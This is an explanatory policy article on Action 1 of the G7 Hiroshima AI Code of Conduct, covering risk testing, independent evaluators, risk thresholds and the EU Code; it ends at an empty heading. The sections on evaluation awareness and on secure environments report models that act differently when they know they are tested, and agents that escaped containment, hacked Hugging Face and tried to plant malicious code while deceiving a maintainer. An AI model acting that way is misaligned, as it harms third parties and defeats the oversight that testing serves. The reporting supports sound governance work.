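# Action 1 of the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct: Identifying, Testing for and Mitigating AI Risks

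## What Action 1 asks of AI developers and where it came from

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (the Hiroshima code) is a list of eleven voluntary actions for organisations that build the most advanced AI systems. The G7, a forum of seven rich democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) in which the European Union also takes part, published the code on 30 October 2023. Action 1 asks developers to identify, evaluate and mitigate the risks of a system throughout its life. In practice, much of this work is testing whether a model could, for example, help someone build a weapon or break into a network, and then acting on the results.

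### From the Hiroshima summit to the code

The code is named after the summit that Japan hosted in Hiroshima in May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the *Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Hiroshima Leaders' Communiqué* (2023), the leaders told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, and to hold its discussions by the end of the year. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and the Global Partnership on AI were to help. The leaders suggested governance, copyright, transparency, disinformation and responsible use as topics, but not weapons or cyberattacks.

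In September the G7 ministers endorsed a package made up of an OECD report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI, guiding principles for everyone who works with AI, a code of conduct for developers, and some joint projects. The leaders welcomed the code and a set of principles for developers in their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), and called on developers to commit to applying the code. Other governments have since lent their support. The process's "Friends Group" included 66 countries and regions as of March 2026, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group.

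The code is voluntary and contains no penalties. The G7 describes it as guidance for organisations to follow while governments develop more lasting or more detailed rules, and leaves each jurisdiction free to implement it in its own way. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) classes it as soft law, meaning norms that nobody can enforce directly but that may still have effects. For example, companies can refer to such a code in their contracts, and courts can take it into account when deciding liability. CAIDP supports the process, but in June 2025 it told G7 leaders that voluntary commitments would not give the legal clarity needed to protect human rights, and urged them to write enforceable rules.

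The code is also vague about which developers it addresses. It defines "advanced AI systems" circularly as "the most advanced AI systems", including the most advanced foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many uses) and generative systems, and it sets no threshold of size or ability. Habuka and Socol de la Osa think the G7 probably wanted room to adapt as the technology changed, which is plausible. But the maker of a middling model cannot tell from the text whether the G7 meant the code to cover that model.

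### Action 1, clause by clause

Action 1 asks developers to take "appropriate measures" to identify, evaluate and mitigate risks at every stage of the AI lifecycle, which the G7 lists as design, development, deployment and use. These measures apply while developers build a system, before they release it and for as long as it stays in use.

Under Action 1, developers should run their own tests and also use "independent external" ones, a phrase the G7 leaves undefined. They should combine several methods, and the text's one example is red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. When testers find a risk or vulnerability, the developer should apply an appropriate measure to make it less likely or less harmful. This could mean adding a safeguard to the model, restricting access, or not releasing it. The aim is that systems "do not pose unreasonable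 risks", a standard the G7 also leaves undefined.

Under Action 1, developers should "seek to enable traceability" for datasets, processes and decisions, so that someone can later reconstruct what went into the system and who decided what. The G7 presents this as a way to support testing. For example, if a red-teamer gets a model to give usable instructions for making a toxin, the developer will want to know which training data or decision allowed it. Developers should also document their measures and keep the technical documentation up to date, but Action 1 does not require them to show these documents to anyone.

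Testing should take place in secure environments and at several checkpoints, especially before deployment. The G7 does not define a secure environment or specify the number of checkpoints. Secure environments are presumably meant to prevent a model that has not yet passed its tests from leaking or acting on the outside world while testers try to provoke harmful behavior. The tests should cover accidental as well as intentional harm, so testing only for malicious use is not enough.

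After a list of seven risk areas, Action 1 ends with two broader requests. Developers should work with others across sectors to assess and adopt mitigations, "in particular" for systemic risks (again undefined). They should also try to advance research in areas such as security, bias, robustness against misuse, and interpretability, the study of why a model produces what it does.

### How much the wording leaves open

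Nearly every verb in Action 1 is qualified. The G7 used "must" only once in the entire code, for human rights obligations that states already had, and used "should" for developers. The central sentence on safety has three qualifiers in a row. It says testing and mitigation measures "should, for example, seek to ensure" that systems are trustworthy, safe and secure. A developer that tried to ensure this and failed has still complied. Arguably, so has one that pursued some other goal, since this one is only an example.

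The strongest verb in Action 1 is "commit", and it applies to paying attention and collaborating. Organisations "commit to devote attention" to the seven risk areas, "as appropriate", and commit to work with others on mitigation. They "should" run tests at several checkpoints and address what the tests reveal through "appropriate mitigation". The wording is also odd because governments wrote "organizations commit" into a document that no organisation had to sign, and a developer that never endorsed it has made no commitment.

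Organisations are also to follow all eleven actions "in a manner that is commensurate to the risks". Some such clause is necessary, because the maker of a music generator shouldn't have to spend months on pathogen tests. But the code leaves it to the developer alone to judge how large the risks are, and a developer often cannot know that until it has tested. A company that expects little danger can therefore test lightly, find little, and treat the result as proof that more testing wasn't needed.

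Action 1 is vague compared with a statute, but more specific than the ethical principles that governments had been issuing for years. In *Securing the Future of GenAI*, a summary of a workshop of policy and technology experts, Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues (2024) judged the code unusually specific about who is responsible and what they should do. The G7's companion document, *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, supports this judgment. Its Principle 1 consists of a paragraph almost identical to the opening of Action 1. The G7 included the technical documentation, the secure environments, the checkpoints and the list of risks only in the code.

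### The seven risk areas and the White House list

The list closely resembles one in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which sets out eight voluntary commitments that seven leading AI companies made to the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The first commitment is to internal and external red-teaming, and it lists five areas that deserve special attention.

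| G7, October 2023 | White House, July 2023 | What the G7 changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as lower barriers to developing, acquiring or using weapons, including for non-state actors | Biological, chemical and radiological risks, with the same worry about barriers | Added nuclear risks and non-state actors |
| Offensive cyber capabilities: discovering vulnerabilities, exploiting them, operational use | Cyber capabilities, with the same three examples | Added the word "offensive" |
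| Health and safety, including system interaction, tool use, control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure | System interaction and tool use, including control of physical systems | Added health, safety and critical infrastructure |
| Models that copy themselves or train other models | Models that copy themselves | Added the training of other models |
| Risks to society, individuals and communities, such as bias, discrimination and breaches of law, including on privacy and data protection | Societal risks, such as bias and discrimination | Added individuals, communities and breaches of law |
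| Threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation and harm to privacy | No entry | New |
| An event that sets off a chain reaction, with serious effects on up to a whole city, field of activity or community | No entry | New |

In the first four rows, the two texts share whole phrases. The G7 kept the American caveat that cyber capabilities can have useful defensive applications and may belong in a system. Attackers and engineers who patch software both need to find its flaws, so developers can't decide whether to remove that skill just because a test reveals it.

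Some of the additions are brief but broad in scope. Self-replication is worrying because people may struggle to shut down a model that can copy itself onto other machines. A model that trains other models could also pass on abilities or flaws that nobody has tested for in the new system. The mention of critical infrastructure makes the concern about tool use more concrete, since it covers systems such as power grids and water supplies.

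The last row is the odd one out because it describes the size of a harm, while the other six each name a kind of harm or a capability. A cyberattack that blacked out a city would therefore belong in the second, third and seventh rows. The G7 gives no example of a chain reaction and doesn't explain how one would happen, though this row is probably the closest to what it means by "systemic risks" in the next sentence. Privacy also appears in two rows. The list works better as a set of reminders about where to look than as a classification that would let an outsider compare two developers area by area.

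The wording around the two lists also differs, and the G7's is not always more demanding. In the White House commitments, companies promised to "give significant attention" to their five areas. The Hiroshima code changed this to attention "as appropriate". The American commitments applied only to generative models more powerful overall than any then on the market, and named GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the models for comparison. That scope is narrow, but it gives developers something to measure their models against. Action 1 includes an instruction to mitigate what red-teamers find, as well as provisions on traceability and on checkpoints across the lifecycle, all of which are missing from the first American commitment.

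American officials intended the G7 code to build on the White House commitments. When the White House announced the commitments, it said it would work with allies on an international code of conduct. A week later, Secretary of State Blinken and Commerce Secretary Raimondo wrote in *To shape the future of AI, we must act quickly* that the United States would use the Hiroshima process to "expand and internationalise these commitments". In May 2024, the U.S. State Department's *United States International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* (2024) described this as done, in a passage that *U.S. Leads Global Efforts in AI Governance and Trust* reproduces. *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, from Inflection AI, one of the original seven companies, also describes the code as building on the White House commitments.

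According to the European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles*, the EU and the other G7 members developed the guiding principles jointly, with the help of a stakeholder survey, and the principles then served as the basis for the code. The code itself names the OECD's AI Principles as its foundation and does not mention the White House. These accounts are compatible. The list of risks is the part of Action 1 that most resembles the American text, and the code did not take it from the guiding principles, which contain no such list. This fits well with an American origin for the list, although the texts alone cannot show who added it.

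The G7 promised to review and update the code as necessary, but it does not seem to have changed the text. CAIDP's list of documents, with entries up to March 2026, contains only the October 2023 version. The changes it records since then concern the arrangements around the code, chiefly the questionnaire organisations use to report on it. Action 1's list of risks therefore dates from when GPT-4 was the industry frontier.

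### Where Action 1 stops

Three other actions are easy to confuse with Action 1. Action 2 covers vulnerabilities, incidents and patterns of misuse discovered after deployment, and the G7 suggests bounties and contests to encourage outsiders to report them. The boundary between the two is unclear because Action 1 also applies during deployment. Roughly, Action 1 covers a developer testing a released model for new dangers, and Action 2 covers a developer handling a user's report of an actual failure.

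Publication falls under Action 3, which calls for transparency reports on all significant new releases, with details of the evaluations and the results of red-teaming. The White House commitments had put disclosure of red-teaming procedures in the same paragraph as the red-teaming itself. Because the G7 separated them, a developer could in principle carry out Action 1 in full without telling the public anything about it.

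Action 5 concerns the organisation more than the model. Under it, developers should adopt and disclose risk management policies, keep them up to date and train staff to follow them. A company with an excellent policy could still run poor tests under Action 1.

Two other kinds of document cover much of the same ground in more detail. One is the frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. These policies typically use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stated safeguards once a model reaches them.

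Providers of general-purpose AI models may sign the EU Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's binding law on AI. The code's safety provisions deal with systemic risk, which EU law defines as a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The Hiroshima code does not define the term.

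## Testing across the lifecycle, by developers and by independent outsiders

Besides red-teaming, the one method that Action 1 names, developers and outsiders use capability evaluations and audits. Each method answers a different question.

### Evaluations, red-teaming and audits

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. Testers give it a fixed set of tasks, such as finding flaws in a piece of software, and count how many it completes. The score is a minimum, because better instructions, more time or extra tools often raise it. A low score may mean only that the testers failed to bring out the model's full ability.

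Red-teamers search for failures, changing their approach as they go. They can prove that a weakness exists, but not that there is none. They can test safeguards as well as models. In 2026 METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks probing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision). They found vulnerabilities, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

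An auditor checks whether the evidence supports a claim or whether the developer followed a rule, and may never use the model. METR (2026) did something like this with part of a risk report that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, issued in February 2026. Anthropic had concluded that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and relied on other evidence, including its own evaluations of the model. Anthropic had used a staff survey that was too small and too coarse to show much, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". The review gave readers a reason to examine Anthropic's next report more closely.

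Audits need something definite to check. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this is mostly missing for the risk of losing control of AI. Companies do not make standardised claims that an outsider could verify or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. An auditor could still establish simpler facts, such as whether a developer ran a test before or after release.

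### One model, four checkpoints

To see where Action 1's "several checkpoints" might fall, consider a developer training a new model that is good at programming.

During training, the developer can test saved copies of the unfinished model. If each copy finds more software flaws than the one before, the developer has an early warning and can tighten security before the model is complete. But an unfinished model often follows instructions badly and may fail tasks that it will manage after a few more weeks of training, so reassuring results at this stage soon go out of date.

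The next checkpoint comes before the company's own staff start using the model. Tests at this stage should examine what it might do with access to internal code and computers. They can show how it behaves on a sample of ordinary work, but not what will happen once hundreds of employees give it jobs that no tester thought of. This checkpoint is easy to skip because nothing has reached the public yet. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that a model can already be helping to build its successor while outsiders know only the previous generation. Action 1 mentions "deployment" and "placement on the market" separately, which suggests that internal use counts as deployment. But the G7 does not say so, and a developer could read both phrases as meaning release.

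Tests before release can be the most complete because the model and its safeguards are both finished. The developer needs to test the model with the safeguards off, to learn what it can do, and with them on, to learn how easily someone could get around them. Neither test will show what users will later build around the model.

After an update, testers can rerun the old tests and compare the scores. This catches problems such as a safeguard that has stopped working, but it can miss a new ability that the old tests never covered. An update may create such an ability without changing the model itself, for example by giving it a web browser and a longer time limit.

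### What makes an outsider independent

An external tester is anyone from outside the company, while an independent one can also reach an unwelcome conclusion and tell people about it. The G7 uses the two words together, as do more recent commitments. In September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The signatories pledged to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators", according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

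To judge such a promise, a reader needs to know who chooses the method, who pays, what access the tester gets and who may publish the results.

When a developer hires a security firm under a confidentiality agreement, the testing is external but hard to call independent. Even if the firm is excellent and sees everything it asks for, the developer sets the task, pays the firm and decides whether anyone else reads the report. The testing can still make the model safer, since the developer learns about flaws it can fix.

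Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, a consulting company, shows how complicated paying for independent evaluation can become. In September 2026, Anthropic chose Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, where they will red-team new models and test safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic is paying for the evaluations directly, and Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic said that pooled or government money would be better, but that neither source existed yet. There were also no standards for what such evaluators may see or must report, so those terms depend on the contract.

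A government institute avoids the payment problem. The UK's AI Security Institute runs on public money, and in August 2026 it disclosed that agents using Anthropic and OpenAI models had misbehaved in its tests, which was awkward for both companies and for the institute. A government institute is more likely to have trouble with access, because the developer can refuse, delay or set conditions unless a law entitles the institute to test the model. Public funding also does not guarantee publication, because governments have their own interests, including secrecy about weapons and cyberattacks.

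### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's recent work falls between these cases, because METR controls its conclusions but the company controls much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from AI. This bears directly on one of Action 1's seven risk areas, models "training other models". If each model helps to produce a better one, models could improve faster than they can be tested.

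The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and saw data on training, computing power, staffing and AI use. According to a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Brinsa notes that METR neither asked for nor got a chance to try the unreleased models. The assessment was therefore closer to an audit of records than to a capability evaluation.

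Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The published part of their evidence is a composite of many benchmarks, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, so the benchmark results alone support "twice as fast" less strongly than all the evidence METR had.

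METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's finding that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. In Action 1's terms, models were helping people train other models but were not yet doing it alone. Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this could change soon.

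Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how quickly training methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. Anthropic said the missing details could help other developers speed up. That is a serious reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI development might increase the risk under study. But Anthropic alone decided what to remove, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal.

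The limits went beyond redaction. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR also warned that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Even so, the arrangement revealed information missing from Anthropic's public documents. In August the company had written publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Its private report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but judged that the public report understated the acceleration, and Anthropic allowed METR to publish that judgment.

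In an earlier review, METR had less access and Anthropic had tighter formal control over publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but redacted nothing. Two reviews are too few to establish a pattern, but deeper access could plausibly lead to heavier redaction, because the evaluator sees more that the company wants to protect.

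METR chose its own method and took no money from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of the company's models. Gyges (2026) still concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, arguing that METR is too small and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to step aside. One member of the team for the November assessment had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

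Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its criticism of the August report. That criticism weakens the suspicion that friendly evaluators will keep quiet. But the point about authority remains, since METR cannot make Anthropic act on its objections.

### When the EU Code requires outside evaluators

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more definite than Action 1. Companies that sign it commit to having qualified independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to doing their own testing.

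A company may go without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable earlier model for the risk in question. The second is when the company searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that second case, it must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

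Qualified evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience in testing models, and adequate information security. They must also agree to protect any commercial secrets their work involves. A paid contractor could meet all these criteria, which mainly concern competence and discretion, so a regulator would still have to examine closely what "independent" means.

The chapter is stricter about publication once a model is on the market. Signatories commit to giving some outside evaluators free access for research and not retaliating against those who follow the disclosure rules. Anthropic's redactions had no time limit, but under these rules a company normally cannot delay publication of findings for more than 30 business days, though it may take longer if publication would materially increase the risk.

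The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, found little outside testing. For its July 2025 AI Safety Index, the institute collected public documents and sent companies a questionnaire, and a panel of experts graded seven developers on 33 indicators. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive testing for capabilities that could lead to large-scale harm, such as bioterrorism. One reviewer had very little confidence that companies would detect such capabilities in time, partly because they invested so little in outside evaluations. The method favours companies that disclose a lot, so a developer that tests thoroughly in private would get a poor grade. In the December 2025 edition, which covered eight companies, the best overall grade was still a C+. Both editions came out before Anthropic invited evaluators to work inside the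 company.

### Models that recognise a test

Even a fully independent tester may get misleading results, because a model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) showed that leading models could often tell. The researchers gave models 1,000 samples, a mix of test material and records of real use, and asked them to tell the two apart. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

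In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI found that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they were more aware of being tested. A good test result may therefore overstate how well a model will behave in ordinary use.

Cotra notes that when a model scores well on a company's alignment benchmarks, which are meant to show whether it acts as intended, it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught it to game them. More realistic tests help. Monitoring the model after release also helps, which is a practical reason for Action 1 to cover the whole lifecycle.

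### Agents that leave the test environment

Action 1 calls for testing in "secure environments", and events in 2026 showed why they are needed. In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, Moody (2026) counts three major incidents by September in which agents escaped the environments meant to contain them and took unauthorised actions. In one, OpenAI's agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports an investigation of the incident by two METR staff and a Redwood Research contractor.

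Another incident happened at the UK institute, whose independence did not make its test environment secure. Abdullahi (2026), in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, reported that agents using Anthropic and OpenAI models acted without permission 19 times during the institute's cyber tests, in cases that involved real outside systems. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and to deceive its maintainer. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, according to Alspach (2026), in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm.

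Cutting off an agent's internet access stops it from attacking a stranger's website, but testers then can't see how it would behave with the tools its users will give it. The agent may also recognise an artificial setting as a test more easily. The institute's permissive tests let the agents reach real people. Australia's cyber security agency now offers guidance called *Securing AI testing environments*.

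## When a risk is unreasonable, and what must then be done

After testing, a developer has to decide whether the remaining risk is small enough to go ahead. Under Action 1, advanced AI systems should not pose "unreasonable risks", but the G7 did not set a numerical threshold for such risks, give an example of one or specify who should judge them.

### A standard without a measure

American lawyers have used similar words for decades. Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Act in 1972 to protect the public from "unreasonable risks of injury". In negligence cases, judges sometimes apply a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Under this formula, someone who omits a precaution is at fault if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and would remove a one-in-a-thousand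 chance of $10 billion in damage. The expected loss is $10 million, more than the safeguard costs, so omitting it is unreasonable.

The G7 does not mention this formula, and for something like an engineered epidemic, any estimate of P would be close to guesswork. But the formula shows that whether a risk is unreasonable depends on the cost of reducing it as well as its size, so even a small risk can be unreasonable if the fix is cheap.

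There are decent reasons for leaving the standard open. The code covers very different systems, from music generators to the largest general models, and no single limit would suit them all. Any number the G7 had chosen in 2023 would probably be outdated by now. The members would also have struggled to agree on a shared limit in a few months, because their laws differ. The EU has a binding AI Act, while Habuka and Socol de la Osa describe Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States as preferring lighter rules for particular sectors.

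The drawback is that each developer sets its own threshold for unreasonable risk. Two companies could get the same worrying result from the same test, make opposite decisions about release, and both claim to have followed Action 1. A company could also lower its threshold from one model to the next without anyone noticing. Anthropic concedes much of this in its frontier safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), warning that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment and mitigation. Anthropic would prefer third parties to decide whose safety arguments are adequate.

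The need for flexibility is a good argument against putting a single numerical limit in the G7 text, but a much weaker one against asking each developer to write down its own limit before testing. This would suit a music company as well as a maker of frontier models.

Habuka and Socol de la Osa think the code's lack of specificity limits its practical use, and they propose improvements in several areas, including stakeholder engagement and ethics. Their proposals on terminology and risk management bear most directly on what counts as an unreasonable risk. They suggest the G7 could add a glossary, or at least an agreed method for classifying systems, perhaps by computing power, training data or the kinds of input and output they handle. It could also strengthen risk management with a fuller list of typical risks, including job losses and environmental damage, and a scheme that sorts systems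 by their potential for harm. They suggest drawing on the EU's categories for this scheme and on existing standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001 and the American NIST framework, for the management process.

These proposals would help a developer work out whether the code covers its model and which risks to examine. They would help less in deciding which risks are "unreasonable", because a glossary can't settle how much danger people should accept. Habuka and Socol de la Osa describe the aim as reducing risks to a level that "relevant stakeholders deem acceptable", but Action 1 does not require the developer to ask any stakeholders.

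### Capability thresholds in place of a definition

Frontier safety frameworks mostly avoid defining acceptable risk directly and rely on capability thresholds instead.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe and to use it. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon whose consequences would be comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic also has thresholds for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings and for automating research.

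The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI defines the severe harm it wants to prevent as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This definition is more concrete than anything in Action 1, but it does not say what probability of such harm is acceptable.

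Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, they cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and machine-learning research, while the company takes a more exploratory approach to misalignment. It sets an alert below each level so that it has time to respond. Before releasing a model that has reached a level, it prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards keep the risk acceptable.

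A threshold gives testers something to look for and lets outsiders ask a company a precise question, but applying it still requires judgment. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. The company has also revised the threshold several times. In July 2026 it specified that the threshold is not met if AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace stays constant. This change is sensible because the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, but it was made by the company whose models are being assessed.

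### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

The most contested question is what a developer should do when its safeguards are not ready. Anthropic's original 2023 policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the old policy as a set of capability levels, each with the protections needed to keep risk acceptable.

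Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding standards are now in the industry list, and Anthropic will not commit to following them if other companies do not. The new version also replaces the general promise to pause with a commitment to delay in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case. Anthropic will then match their level of protection before going ahead.

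Critics worry most about the situation between these two, a close race in which some competitors are careless. In such a race, Anthropic may go ahead even if it thinks the industry as a whole is creating a high risk, arguing that its own models add relatively little to it. If that argument plays a major role, the company must publish an analysis of its competitors and of the benefits of continuing. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of its directors, must both approve.

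Anthropic's reason is that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. In a statement reported by Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, still holds a version of this view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build it first, but argues that the industry should slow down.

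Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. In a companion post, Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic was replacing hard barriers to release with arguments that seem reasonable to Anthropic. The company had always been free to revise its policy, so its promises were never unbreakable. But a commitment to stop is only useful if the company keeps it even when stopping would mean a large loss.

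The collective action argument is plausible in a race with careless rivals, but Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it described had "not yet arisen". It could have kept the general promise and added an exception for that case. Instead, it limited the promise to exceptional cases. A later revision, version 3.1, made clear that the company may still pause whenever it thinks it should, but this gives outsiders no reason to expect a pause.

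### How the EU Code reaches a decision

Under the Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code of Practice, a developer also chooses its own limits, but it has to write them down, justify them and give them to the EU's AI Office. The process then runs from identifying risks to deciding whether to proceed.

The developer begins with four systemic risks that the Code specifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also search for others, so it lists possible dangers to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and considers which of them the model could cause on a large scale. For each systemic risk it finds, it writes scenarios of how the harm might occur.

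The developer next analyses the risk by collecting general information, such as research and records of past incidents, testing the model, and working out how the model's capabilities could lead to harm. It then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, in numbers or in words. After release, it keeps watching for evidence that the estimate was wrong.

The developer decides whether a risk is acceptable by comparing the result with tiers defined in its own framework. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what its models can already do. The comparison includes a safety margin. Suppose a company requires extra safeguards for any model that can guide a novice through half the steps of a hazardous procedure, and its model manages 42 percent. If better prompting could plausibly add ten percentage points, the company should treat the tier as reached. The margin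 must also allow for safeguards that fail or that users get around.

The developer adds safety and security mitigations, then reassesses the risk with them in place. Signatories commit to proceed with development, release or use only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must take measures such as withholding, restricting or recalling the model, and then repeat the assessment.

This improves on Action 1 because a regulator can compare a company's decision with a limit set earlier, but the company still sets that limit itself. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) warns that extensive discretion for providers could weaken the EU's constraints on agents. It also criticises the AI Act for assuming that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, which is a poor fit for agents that act and adapt on their own.

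### Which of Action 1's risks the others cover

All these instruments are more precise than Action 1, and most are narrower. The table uses version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework, OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's of September 2025.

| Action 1's risk area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical and biological | Chemical and biological | All four | All four |
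| Offensive cyber capabilities | No threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Health, safety and critical infrastructure | No separate threshold | No separate threshold | No separate threshold | If the search finds a systemic risk |
| Models that copy themselves or train others | Automated research | Self-improvement | Machine-learning research | Under loss of control |
| Bias, discrimination and breaches of law | No | No | No | If the search finds a systemic risk |
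| Democracy, human rights and disinformation | No | No | Partly, under manipulation | Partly, under manipulation; the rest if the search finds a systemic risk |
| Chain reactions affecting a city or community | No separate threshold | No separate threshold | No separate threshold | If the search finds a systemic risk |

The companies address some of the risks in the empty cells by other means. Anthropic, for example, deals with other harms through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. But a developer with an excellent frontier safety framework may have no published threshold for discrimination, which leaves "unreasonable" undefined for that risk. The frameworks are narrow partly by design, because thresholds suit abilities that testers can measure before release, while discrimination often depends on who uses a model and for what.

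### A worked example: help with a biological weapon

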